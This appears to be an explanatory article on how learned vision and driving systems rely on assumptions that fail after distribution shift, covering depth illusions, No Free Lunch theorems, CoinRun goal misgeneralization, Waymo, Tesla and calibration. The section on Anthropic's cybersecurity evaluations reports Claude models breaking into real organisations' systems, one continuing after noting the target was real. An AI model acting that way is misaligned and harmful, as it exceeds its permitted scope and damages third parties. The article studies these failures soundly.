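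The test cannot show how generators handle light from below, since none of the photographs contains any. A generator that always put the light above the ball would score no worse for it. The test therefore has a built-in assumption that light comes from above, which is the assumption a researcher might want to use it to detect. ShadowBench has a similar gap because its shadows lie on the ground, and only a light above the ground can cast them. Photographing the same rooms with a lamp on the floor would fill the gap in the generator test.

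### Judging distance from a single picture

Estimating distance from one photograph involves a similar shortage of information, since a small car nearby and a large car far away can produce the same image. In 2019 Tom van Dijk and Guido de Croon found that networks trained on road scenes relied mainly on an obstacle's vertical position in the image and made little use of its apparent size.

Height in the picture is a good guide on a flat road. If the camera's height is fixed, the distance to an object is

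distance = focal length × camera height / distance of the object's base below the horizon in the image

For a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 700 pixels, an object whose base is 70 pixels below the horizon is 15 metres away. This rule works for obstacles the network has never encountered, because it doesn't depend on what they are. But it assumes the camera is level. If the front of the car dips one degree under braking, the object moves up about 12 pixels in the picture, and a system that ignored the tilt would place it about 18 metres away. Van Dijk and de Croon found that the networks only partly corrected for such tilts.

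Models trained on larger and more varied image collections must handle images from many cameras, but they still need assumptions about what a pattern in an image represents. A model that treats every photograph as a view of a real scene rather than a flat picture will usually be right, because most photographs are not of pictures.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. They filmed printed pictures, video screens and paintings on walls or floors, and measured the true depth with a laser-based camera. They scored each method by its error in disparity, how far a point shifts between the images from the left and right cameras. Nearby points shift more, so an error in disparity means an error in depth.

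| Method | What it uses | Average error in pixels | Points wrong by more than 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 5.81 | 61.45% |
| Marigold | One image | 21.16 | 65.67% |
| DepthPro, with its scale corrected | One image | 4.36 | 44.98% |
| VGGT | Several images | 6.16 | 53.32% |
| Dust3R | Several images | 6.74 | 52.89% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Matching points in two images | 1.62 | 24.32% |

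The models that used one image could not reliably detect the trick. Correcting the scale of DepthPro's output with the true measurements reduced its error, but DepthPro was still far less accurate than RAFT-Stereo, which finds the same point in both images and calculates its depth from the shift.

VGGT and Dust3R can also compare multiple views, but on average they did no better than Depth Anything V2 from a single view. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards the depth that a single image suggests. Langer and Bülthoff's observers also relied on an assumption about shape even though the pictures contained better evidence.

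Adding a second camera replaces an assumption about pictures with one about materials, because stereo matching assumes that a point on a surface looks much the same from both cameras. Glass and mirrors violate this assumption. On a separate set of images, RAFT-Stereo was wrong by more than 2 pixels at 67.84 per cent of points on transparent surfaces, compared with 13.10 per cent elsewhere.

One model could pass an assumption on to another through training data. Yao and colleagues used Depth Anything V2 to estimate depth in web videos, and its estimates were completely wrong for the illusions. They corrected these by marking each illusion by hand and fitting a flat plane to the surface around it. Any model trained on the uncorrected estimates would have learned that the painted objects were solid.

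### When the surroundings disappear

A depth model's prediction for a flat painting on a road can depend on how much of the road is in the picture. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) give an example in which Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted a flat road from a full street scene. When they cropped the image to the painted area, removing the surroundings that showed the road was flat, the same model predicted a solid obstacle. People looking at a disc on a blank page similarly lack surrounding cues.

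Nguyen and colleagues collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that suggest depth on flat or gently curved surfaces. They made four crops of each and measured how sharply the predicted surface bent inside the painted area. A flat surface should score near zero whatever its slope. In a control test, an edited image without an illusion scored about 54, while the version with the illusion scored about 861.

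Across the whole collection, the large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 994.6. Other existing models scored between 459.8 (a small version of the original Depth Anything) and 2,083 (DepthFM). These scores measure false relief, not the height of an imagined obstacle in centimetres. A model that smoothed every surface would also score well, however badly it judged real objects.

Many of these paintings are meant to look solid to people, so the models share an assumption with human viewers. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues measured how often people made the same mistakes on their images. A pedestrian can step to one side and see that the painting is flat, but a model given a single photograph has only one viewpoint. A fair comparison would have people view the same cropped photographs briefly, with one eye.

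Giving up the assumption altogether would also cause mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues retrained a small part of Depth Anything V2 to reduce false relief in painted areas while keeping its estimates for everything else, which lowered its score to 58.64. When they left out the part of the training that protected ordinary scenes, the score fell further, to 42.83. But the model also flattened some real objects, and its accuracy at judging which of two points was nearer dropped from 96.08 to 94.00 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tested whether their corrected model still detects real potholes, kerbs and speed bumps.

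## What learned systems take for granted and how deployment breaks it

A well-known argument shows that examples alone never determine what to do with a case that is not among them, so a learner cannot avoid the trade-off in Nguyen and colleagues' retraining by making no assumptions.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the argument in 1980. He used "bias" for anything that leads a learner to choose one generalisation over another, "other than strict consistency with the instances", in the definition that Gordon and desJardins quote. Researchers now usually call this inductive bias. The argument has four steps:

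1. A learner's examples cover only some of the cases it will meet.
2. For any case the examples leave out, some possible rules fit every example and give one answer, while others fit just as well and give the opposite answer.
3. The examples therefore cannot show which of these rules to use.
4. A learner that still gives an answer must favour one rule for some other reason, and that reason is its inductive bias.

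A learner could escape the conclusion by excluding some rules in advance, but excluding them would itself be a bias.

Suppose a learner has to label shaded discs as bumps or dents, and each disc is bright at the top, bottom, left or right. Each of these four kinds of disc can have either label, so there are 16 possible rules. The examples show that discs bright at the top are bumps and discs bright at the bottom are dents, which leaves four rules.

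| Rule | Bright at top | Bright at bottom | Bright at left | Bright at right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bump | Dent | Bump | Bump |
| B | Bump | Dent | Bump | Dent |
| C | Bump | Dent | Dent | Bump |
| D | Bump | Dent | Dent | Dent |

Two of these rules classify a disc that is bright on the left as a bump, and two classify it as a dent, so a vote would end in a tie. If the learner assumes that a single light illuminates every disc, it can discard A and D, because discs with opposite shading then cannot have the same shape. If it also assumes that the light is slightly to the left, as people tend to, only B remains, though neither assumption comes from the examples.

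A bias can also make the correct rule impossible to learn. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, pointed out that this can happen when a programmer fixes the language in which a learner states its rules, because that language may be unable to express the correct one. A learner whose language includes "bright at the top" but nothing about lamps could never learn that a bump is bright on the side facing the lamp, however many examples it received.

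*No Free Lunch Theorems*, an online overview, traces the underlying worry to David Hume, who wrote in 1739–40 that seeing two things together many times gives us no reason to infer anything about cases beyond our experience. Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) gave the worry a mathematical form. In the version the overview describes, the labels contain no errors, and a learner is scored by its proportion of wrong answers on cases outside the training examples. If every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, all learning algorithms have the same average error. In the example above, a learner averages one correct answer out of two across rules A to D, whatever it answers for the left and right discs.

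This result undermines some standard ways of checking a learner. Practitioners often choose between methods by cross-validation. They hold back some examples, train each method on the rest and keep the method that does best on the held-back examples. Under Wolpert's conditions, keeping the worst method would work just as well on average. He also showed that low error on the training examples does not by itself make low error on new cases probable, even with many examples and a learner of limited flexibility.

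### The objection that real problems are not random

Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every possible rule, and almost all of those rules describe worlds unlike ours. With 24 directions of shading, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to label each direction as a bump or a dent. If a single light illuminates the discs, the bumps are the discs whose bright edge lies in the half-circle nearest the light. Only 24 of the labelings, about one in 700,000, fit this pattern. In most of the others, the label switches haphazardly between bump and dent as the disc turns. A learner that assumes a single light would therefore do badly in most of these worlds, even though it would do well in ours.

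In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert values the theorems partly because they let researchers compare algorithms without assuming how often each problem occurs. He does not claim that all problems are equally common. If one algorithm does better than another in practice, some fact about the problems must explain why, and researchers should try to identify it. Wolpert argues that nobody has yet formally stated the assumption that makes cross-validation better than its opposite.

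*Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post about how often people misquote these results, points out that a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David contains a different theorem with the same name. The textbook theorem states that for every learner there is some problem on which it is likely to do badly, even though a perfect rule exists and another learner could find it. Because this theorem doesn't average over problems, it avoids the objection about equal weights, but the problem that defeats a particular learner may never arise in practice.

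Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as taking in only data, so that any bias has to be part of the algorithm and needs a justification that covers every use. They argue that many standard algorithms also take in a model, a set of candidate rules that the user chooses for the task. The algorithm can then be a good way to find the best candidate, whatever the task is. The assumption about the world lies in the choice of candidates, which someone who knows the task can defend.

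These replies refute the sceptical conclusion that all learners are equally good, but they do not show that a learner can do without assumptions. They imply that its success depends on how well its assumptions fit the setting, so a high score in one setting is weak evidence about performance in another, where those assumptions may be false.

### Bias, shortcut or justified assumption

An assumption in a learned system may come from the system's inductive bias. It may also be a shortcut, which is a learned rule that works in training conditions but relies on a feature other than the one the designers intended. An assumption about the environment is justified if it holds often enough to improve the system's answers where the system is used. A single rule can fit more than one of these descriptions because they concern how the learner chooses, what the designers wanted, and what the environment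 is like.

Han and colleagues' network learned its preference for overhead light from its training images, so the preference was not part of the network's initial inductive bias. It was not a shortcut either, because the ambiguous test image contained no better evidence about the shape. The preference would be a justified assumption in a setting where most light comes from above.

The same preference for overhead light becomes a shortcut if a picture shows where the light is and the system ignores it. The designers wanted the system to compare an object's bright side with the position of the light, but the system only checks whether the bright side is at the top. Both rules give the same answer when the light is overhead, so a test set with only overhead light cannot show which rule the system learned.

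People's assumption that light comes from above is best described as a "justified environmental assumption." Outdoor light mostly does come from above, although the leftward bias has no such justification outdoors. In Morgenstern and colleagues' experiment, even barely visible lighting cues could override the assumption, which would not happen if people simply looked for a bright top edge. The assumption may also be an inductive bias in animals that have it from birth, as Hershberger's chickens seemed to, because it could then influence what they learn from their first shaded scenes.

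### Working out the lighting case

Researchers describe training and deployment conditions by how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs. If x is the input and y the correct answer, the probability of a combination is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

Distribution shift is any change in P(x, y) between training and deployment. Its three standard kinds differ in which part of the formula changes.

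| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example with shaded discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, P(x) | The probability of each answer for a given input, P(y given x) | More of the discs have shading that runs from side to side |
| Label shift | How often each answer is correct, P(y) | How often each kind of object produces a given input, P(x given y) | Bumps become more common than dents |
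| Concept shift | The probability of each answer for a given input, P(y given x) | In the purest case, P(x) | The light moves from above to below |

Suppose bumps and dents are equally common. In training, the light comes from above in 80 per cent of scenes and from below in 20 per cent, whatever the shape. In deployment, these percentages are reversed. The next table shows what happens in 100 scenes of each kind.

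| Scene | Where the image is bright | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump lit from above | Top | 40 | 10 |
| Dent lit from above | Bottom | 40 | 10 |
| Bump lit from below | Bottom | 10 | 40 |
| Dent lit from below | Top | 10 | 40 |

A classifier that labels a disc a bump if its top is bright, and a dent if its bottom is bright, is correct whenever the light comes from above. In training, it is correct in 40 + 40 = 80 of 100 scenes, and no other rule based on these images does better. In deployment, it is correct in only 10 + 10 = 20, which is worse than guessing.

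An engineer who watched only the incoming images could not detect this change. In training, 40 + 10 = 50 images out of 100 are bright at the top, and in deployment 10 + 40 = 50 are. Bumps also make up half the scenes in both settings. But the probability that a disc bright at the top is a bump has fallen from 40/50 = 0.8 to 10/50 = 0.2. The classifier's output would not reveal the problem either, because it would still label half the discs as bumps, and any confidence score it gave would still be 80 per cent.

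Label shift would be easier to notice. If bumps rose from 50 to 90 per cent of the objects while the light stayed the same, 74 per cent of the images would be bright at the top.

Collecting more data from the old setting cannot fix the classifier, because it would only make the estimate of 80 per cent more precise, and the correct figure for deployment is 20 per cent. If the classifier estimated the probability of a bump from 100 training images that are bright at the top, its estimate would typically be within about 4 percentage points of the old setting's 80 per cent. With 10,000 such images, the typical error would fall to about 0.4 points.

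However, checking a few answers in the new setting would reveal the problem. If someone checked the true shape of ten discs, a classifier that was still right 80 per cent of the time would have only about a 3 per cent chance of getting five or fewer correct, while one that was right 20 per cent of the time would almost certainly do that badly. Other evidence about the light would also help, since any cast shadows would fall the other way.

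The classifier's accuracy equals the proportion of scenes lit from above. If that proportion fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the classifier would make twice as many mistakes, but its rule would still be the best one available. The rule becomes worse than guessing only when most scenes are lit from below.

### Agents that ignored the coin

Researchers can create this kind of failure deliberately. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a simple video game called CoinRun. They rewarded the agents for reaching a coin after running and jumping past obstacles and enemies. The game generated many different levels, but during training the coin was always at the far end.

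The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they often ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In a similar experiment with mazes, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

During training, the agents earned the same reward whether they headed for the coin or for the end of the level, so they had no reason to prefer the coin. The levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a small percentage of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often.

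The CoinRun agents never saw a coin in the middle of a level during training, so a program that checked for unfamiliar images might have detected the change. That check would not help in the lighting case, where every image of the discs is familiar. The CoinRun agents were small networks trained on a single game, so the experiment shows how a system can learn the wrong rule but does not measure how often current systems do.

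### Traffic lights without power

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

As a precaution, Waymo's cars ask a remote assistant at some dark traffic signals to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for an answer. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that some signals were dark from noon, but that the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service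 at about 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars entered or were already in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This count overstates the problem at dark signals because it includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

The procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but it relied on the assistants receiving few enough requests to answer each one promptly. If they can handle 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive each minute, a queue of 100 builds up in ten minutes, and the last car in it waits five minutes. A car can't tell from a dark signal whether it is the only one in the city or one of hundreds, so asking for help can be sensible for each car and still cause trouble for the fleet. People designed this procedure rather than training a network to learn it, but it too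 failed outside the conditions in which it had worked.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

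### Cameras in poor visibility

A system can also take the quality of its input for granted. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which assists a human driver, perceives the road only through cameras. Glare or airborne dust can hide what is ahead, so Tesla added software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. The US road-safety regulator is investigating whether this software works well enough.

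NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, including one fatal crash. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system either failed to detect the conditions that impaired its view or gave no warning until immediately before impact. They found further crashes in Tesla's replies, in each of which the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a software update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

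An image with no visible car could show an empty road or a road where glare is hiding a car. The system can safely treat the road as empty only if its view is clear, so failing to notice the glare can lead it to conclude wrongly that the road is empty. In a later letter to Tesla, NHTSA described glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common during driving.

In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, but it has not concluded that the system is defective. It is hard to judge from nine incidents how often the system fails without knowing how far people drove with it in poor visibility. There may also have been more than nine, since the regulator believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

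### Real targets in a simulated exercise

Instructions can also give a system a false assumption. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tests its models' hacking skills in exercises with fictional targets. In several of these exercises, the instructions stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet, and models broke into the computer systems of three real organisations.

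According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models being evaluated mostly treated real targets as part of the exercise. The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. One wrote in its reasoning that the target was real but continued its attack. Another considered that possibility in its reasoning but again concluded that it was in a simulation. The third stopped once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

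Realistic details could do little to correct a system's assumption that it is in a simulation because, as Anthropic points out, simulated exercises commonly include them. Suppose the probability of a simulation is 0.95. A convincing company website doesn't change that probability if it is as likely to appear in an exercise as in the real world, but a detail that is 50 times as likely in the real world lowers it to about 0.28.

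Even a well-supported assumption may not justify acting on it. If the probability that an environment is simulated is 0.95, there is still a one in 20 chance that an attack will harm a real organisation. That risk could be a reason to stop even when the environment is much more likely to be simulated than real.

Anthropic later faulted the models' conduct as well as the set-up. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026), the company attributed the harmful actions partly to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In the fourth incident, the model considered in only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages that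 the target might belong to an unrelated third party.

The false instruction therefore explains only part of what happened. The four incidents involved different models and tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison, and a model's written reasoning may leave out some causes of its behaviour.

### Whether more data remove the problem

The CoinRun results partly support the idea that larger and more varied training data will remove these failures. Including a small number of levels with the coin elsewhere in training changed what the agents learned.

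The disc example shows why a few exceptions can matter so much. Suppose each picture also contains a post whose shadow reveals where the light is. A system could learn that a disc is a bump if it is bright at the top, or if it is bright on the side facing the light. If all the training scenes have light from above, both rules are always right, and a million more such pictures would not help the system choose between them. If one scene in a thousand has light from below, a million pictures contain 1,000 that the first rule gets wrong. Those errors favour the second rule, though the system may still learn the first, which is simpler and wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time.

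More data can also make a system look more robust than it is. According to *LAION-C* (Li et al., 2025), this has happened with ImageNet-C, an older image-recognition test that adds effects such as blur and noise to photographs. Models trained on huge collections of web images do well on it, but those collections already contain many blurred and compressed pictures, so the test no longer shows how the models cope with something new. Li and colleagues created six unusual kinds of distortion that were still difficult for recent models. Yet the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, so their robustness did not come only from having seen the test effects before.

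Results on lighting are mixed as well. The best models roughly matched people in Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues' test of materials but did far worse than people in Morita and colleagues' test of missing shadows. Giroux and colleagues found no consistent advantage for newer or larger image generators. None of these studies varied the amount or variety of training data while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot isolate the effect of data.

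Experience on the road has a similar limit. Waymo reported more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving at the time of the power cut. Four months later, one of its unoccupied cars detected possible flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed down but kept going, although the water was too deep to cross safely. Waymo then recalled the driving system used in 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car had detected the hazard, so more examples of what flood water looks like might not have helped unless they also taught it when to stop.

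Training on varied data can make a system less dependent on an assumption if some examples violate the assumption and the input contains more reliable evidence. Developers can deliberately include such examples only if they know which assumption to violate, and they have to anticipate conditions that may not have occurred yet. Some inputs contain no better evidence. For example, even a perfectly trained system would have to rely on how often light comes from above to judge whether a shaded disc on a blank page is a bump or a dent.

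### A predictable weakness

An attacker who knows what a system assumes can deliberately create conditions that violate the assumption. The classifier in the worked example fails in one training scene out of five, but someone who can put a lamp below the object can make it fail every time. Someone who knows that a depth model treats painted relief as solid could paint a false obstacle on a road, without any access to the program. A system's accuracy in ordinary scenes is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy when an attacker chooses the scene.

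## Ways to make systems less dependent on a single assumption

A classifier that uses shading to tell bumps from dents has to assume where the light comes from, so an attacker who controls a lamp can make it wrong every time. Its designers can remove that assumption by fixing a lamp above the camera and taking one picture with the lamp off and another with it on. Light from different sources adds up, so subtracting the first picture from the second leaves only the shading that the lamp produced. Since that light is known to come from above, a disc that is bright at the top must be a bump.

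Designers can also have a system report several answers, vary its training conditions, let it adjust during use, or restrict where it runs. Each remedy has a drawback, and most replace the old assumption with a new one.

### Gathering another cue

A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce identical pixels, so any program that sees only a single picture will give the same answer for both, or the same odds of each answer. Any answer that is right for the bump is wrong for the dent. More computing power cannot change this, but another measurement can if its result differs between the two shapes.

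Stereo can distinguish a bump from a dent without assuming where the light comes from. Suppose two cameras 10 cm apart, each with a focal length of 700 pixels, face a wall one metre away. Points on the wall shift by 700 × 0.1 / 1 = 70 pixels between the two images. The top of a bump 5 cm high shifts by about 74 pixels, and the bottom of a dent 5 cm deep by about 67. From ten metres away, the shifts for the same bump and dent differ by only 0.07 pixels, which is too little to rely on.

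Moving one camera 10 cm sideways gives the same information as a second camera there, as long as nothing in the scene moves between pictures. Touch measures shape directly, but only within reach. Lamps can also help at close range, though their light weakens with distance and sunlight can overwhelm it. Taking one picture under each of three lamps gives three shading equations, which determine both the surface normal and the reflectance if the lamps' directions are known and do not lie in one plane, the surface is matte, and every lamp reaches it.

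Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses and does not use shading. A pulse that comes back after 100 nanoseconds has travelled 30 metres, so the object is 15 metres away. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested combinations of camera, lidar and radar on road recordings that included fog, rain and snow. They scored each system from 0 to 100 on how well it located cars without false alarms. One system scored 41.5 with camera and radar, and 66.4 when they added lidar.

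### Sensors that fail together

An extra sensor can also make a system worse. Park and colleagues added a camera to a system that already used lidar and radar, and sorted the recordings by how much snow, rain or fog obscured the camera's view.

| Sensors | Clear view | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| With a camera added | 70.4 | 65.5 | 30.8 |
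| With a camera weighted by reliability | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

The plain camera helped slightly when its view was clear but did harm when its view was obscured, because the system went on using its images. For the version in the last row, Park and colleagues used recordings labelled as clear or obscured to train part of the network to estimate how reliable each region of the image was. The system then gave unreliable regions less weight. The labels mattered, since the same kind of filter without them lowered the overall score of a different lidar and radar system from 78.6 to 76.4. Adding the camera also slowed the system in the table from 9.75 to 6.95 frames a second.

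A system with two sensors can still depend mostly on one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) distorted the input to five systems that combine a camera with radar. Distorting only the camera images severely reduced the systems' performance, while distorting the radar data reduced it much less. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the systems' strong dependence on detailed camera features. They simulated the distortions on recorded data, so the study does not show how often such failures happen on the road.

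Using more than one sensor helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons. If two sensors each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together only 0.01 per cent of the time. But if fog disables both 0.5 per cent of the time, they fail together at least 50 times as often.

Single-image depth models and stereo matching also share an assumption, which is that the pattern at a point in the image belongs to the surface at that point. Transparent surfaces such as glass violate it. On these, Depth Anything V2 was wrong by more than 2 pixels at 77.98 per cent of points, even worse than RAFT-Stereo. Yao and colleagues combined the two kinds of depth estimate and used a vision-language model to assess which was more reliable in each region. The combined system did better than either method alone but was still wrong at 56.77 per cent of points.

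### Reporting more than one answer

When no other measurement is available, a system can report that two shapes are possible. A model that must give one depth for each point, and is trained to minimize average error, may instead predict a flat surface when the true shape could be either a 5 cm bump or a 5 cm dent. This is worse than picking the wrong shape, because the flat surface matches neither possibility.

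*Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* (2026) studies pictures in which either of two regions could be in front. Its model generates a different answer from each random starting point. In 100 runs on one such picture, the predicted boundaries fell into two groups, close to the two correct solutions, but the model does not always find both. Han and colleagues' model, which recovers shape and material from several frames of a moving object, also gives several shapes for an ambiguous still image.

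Running a model 100 times takes longer than running it once, and a car must still choose one action, but probabilities make that choice easier. Suppose a dark patch on the road has a 0.2 probability of being a pothole, and hitting a pothole is 50 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily. If slowing down unnecessarily counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm of driving on is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the car should slow down. A car that used only the most probable answer, "no pothole", would drive on.

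### When the confidence score is wrong

The pothole calculation depends on the figure of 0.2 being accurate. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. Developers usually check this on examples from the training conditions, so the result applies to those conditions. After the light moves in the worked example, the disc classifier's confidence is still 80 per cent, but only 20 per cent of its answers are right.

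*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Ovadia and colleagues in which real models' calibration got worse after the data shifted, even where accuracy partly held up. It also cites evidence that larger models with more training data tend to be better calibrated in standard tests, so the problem may be smaller in recent systems.

A common correction to a model's confidence, called temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a fixed number, the temperature. A temperature of 3 lowers a confidence of 95 per cent (odds of 19 to 1) to about 73 per cent. But one fixed number cannot suit both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the temperature depend on how unusual the camera's images are. It measures this by the error a network makes when it compresses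 and then rebuilds each image, which is larger for images unlike those in the network's training.

They tested the method on a small robot car that had to predict whether it would stay on its track. The test conditions were darkness, blur, a steering fault and delayed processing, none of which had occurred in training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method they tried. The method detected even the steering fault mainly through the images, because a car that steers badly soon records the track from unusual angles. The method could not detect the reversed light in the disc example, where every image looks familiar.

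Another approach, conformal prediction, gives a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one, say, 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the examples used to set the size of the sets. The disc classifier, which is right 80 per cent of the time in training, could reach 90 per cent by answering "bump or dent" for a random half of the discs and giving a single answer for the rest. If the light then reverses, its single answers are right only 20 per cent of the time, and its sets contain the right answer for 60 per cent of discs.

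*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found a much wider spread in tabular prediction tasks with a shift linked to COVID-19. The prediction sets contained the right answer 83.6 to 99.9 per cent of the time before the shift and 12 to 100 per cent afterwards. Tests for a shift flagged every task, so they could not distinguish the harmless cases from the disastrous ones.

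Larger prediction sets can restore the coverage guarantee, but they are less informative. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) reduced the loss of coverage in image recognition, but the sets became larger. At the extreme, a system that always answers "bump or dent" is never wrong about a disc, but its answer is useless because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

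### Varying the light in training

Developers can also try to prevent a system from learning the assumption. In randomised simulation, they generate training scenes with random lighting, surfaces and camera positions, so that no single lighting direction predicts the answer. Simulation also supplies the true shape of every surface, which is difficult to measure in real scenes. Han and colleagues trained their model for moving objects only on synthetic images, yet it was competitive with specialised methods on photographs of real objects.

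Developers can change the lighting in existing pictures instead of building new scenes. The easiest way is to edit brightness, contrast and colour, but these edits leave the shadows where they were. Image generators can move the shadows, but if a generator places the light wrongly, a system trained on its pictures will learn those errors.

*Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network benefits from learning about the light instead of learning to ignore it. The researchers rendered views from 102,197 camera positions in a simulated environment, each under ten kinds of lighting. In standard training, the network learned to give similar internal descriptions to pictures of the same place and different descriptions to pictures of other places. In the lighting-aware version, the network had to use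 part of the description to group pictures by their lighting. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its descriptions to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.

| Share of the description that had to capture lighting | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 20.23% |
| One-eighth | 21.70% |
| One-eighth, plus one-eighth shared with content | 21.85% |
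| Half | 19.36% |

Each figure is an average of three runs, and the standard errors are at most 0.38 points, so the gain of about 1.5 points is probably real. Reserving half of the description for lighting left too little room for the objects. When Zhu and colleagues used simple image edits instead of realistic lighting, the lighting-aware version gained only 0.4 to 0.5 points, which was within the variation between runs.

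The study's gain is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. The study used the same varied lighting for both versions, so it did not test the effect of varying the light. The lighting-aware network recognised objects 28.9 per cent of the time in photographs taken in poor light, where it should have the greatest advantage, against 28.7 per cent for the standard network. All these accuracies are low, and the researchers acknowledge that their datasets were relatively small.

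### What a system loses without a preference

If randomised training succeeds completely, the system does not assume that light comes from any particular direction, and it loses accuracy wherever that assumption would have been right. The table compares three hypothetical systems that judge shaded discs. The first always assumes light from above. The second makes no assumption and has no other information, so it guesses. The third makes no assumption but can use a cue, such as a cast shadow, that is right 90 per cent of the time.

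| Scenes lit from above | Assumes light from above | Guesses | Uses only the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 90% |

Without a cue, removing the preference for light from above lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points where 80 per cent of scenes are lit from above, and raises it by 30 points where only 20 per cent are. Where 95 per cent of scenes are lit from above, even a good cue is slightly less accurate than the assumption. Removing the preference for convex shapes from Han and colleagues' shading network similarly made it less accurate on six of seven real objects.

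Varied training can aim to weaken a system's assumption that light comes from above, rather than remove it. Human vision makes this assumption weakly enough that even faint lighting cues can override it. A developer can aim for the same by making light from below uncommon in training, rather than as common as light from above.

### Adapting during use

Varied training has to anticipate the new conditions. Test-time adaptation instead changes the system after it meets them, usually in these steps:

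1. The system receives a batch of new images without the correct answers.
2. It calculates something that does not require the answers, such as the average strength of its internal signals, or how well its answers to altered copies of an image agree.
3. It adjusts some of its internal numbers accordingly.
4. It answers, and often carries the adjusted numbers over to the next batch.

The simplest method changes only the normalisation. Many networks subtract a signal's average from each reading and divide the result by the signal's spread, using the average and spread measured in training. Suppose these were 10 and 2, but fog lowers them to 6 and 1. A reading of 7 is fairly high for a foggy image, but the training values convert it to (7 − 10) / 2 = −1.5, which is low. Recalculating the average and spread from the foggy images gives (7 − 6) / 1 = +1.

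Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, measured the effect of recalculating the normalisation on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of distortion. Average accuracy rose from 57.48 to 78.02 per cent. Accuracy rose from 33.9 to 86.9 per cent on images with reduced contrast, but fell from 73.1 to 71.4 per cent on compressed images, which the unchanged network already handled fairly well.

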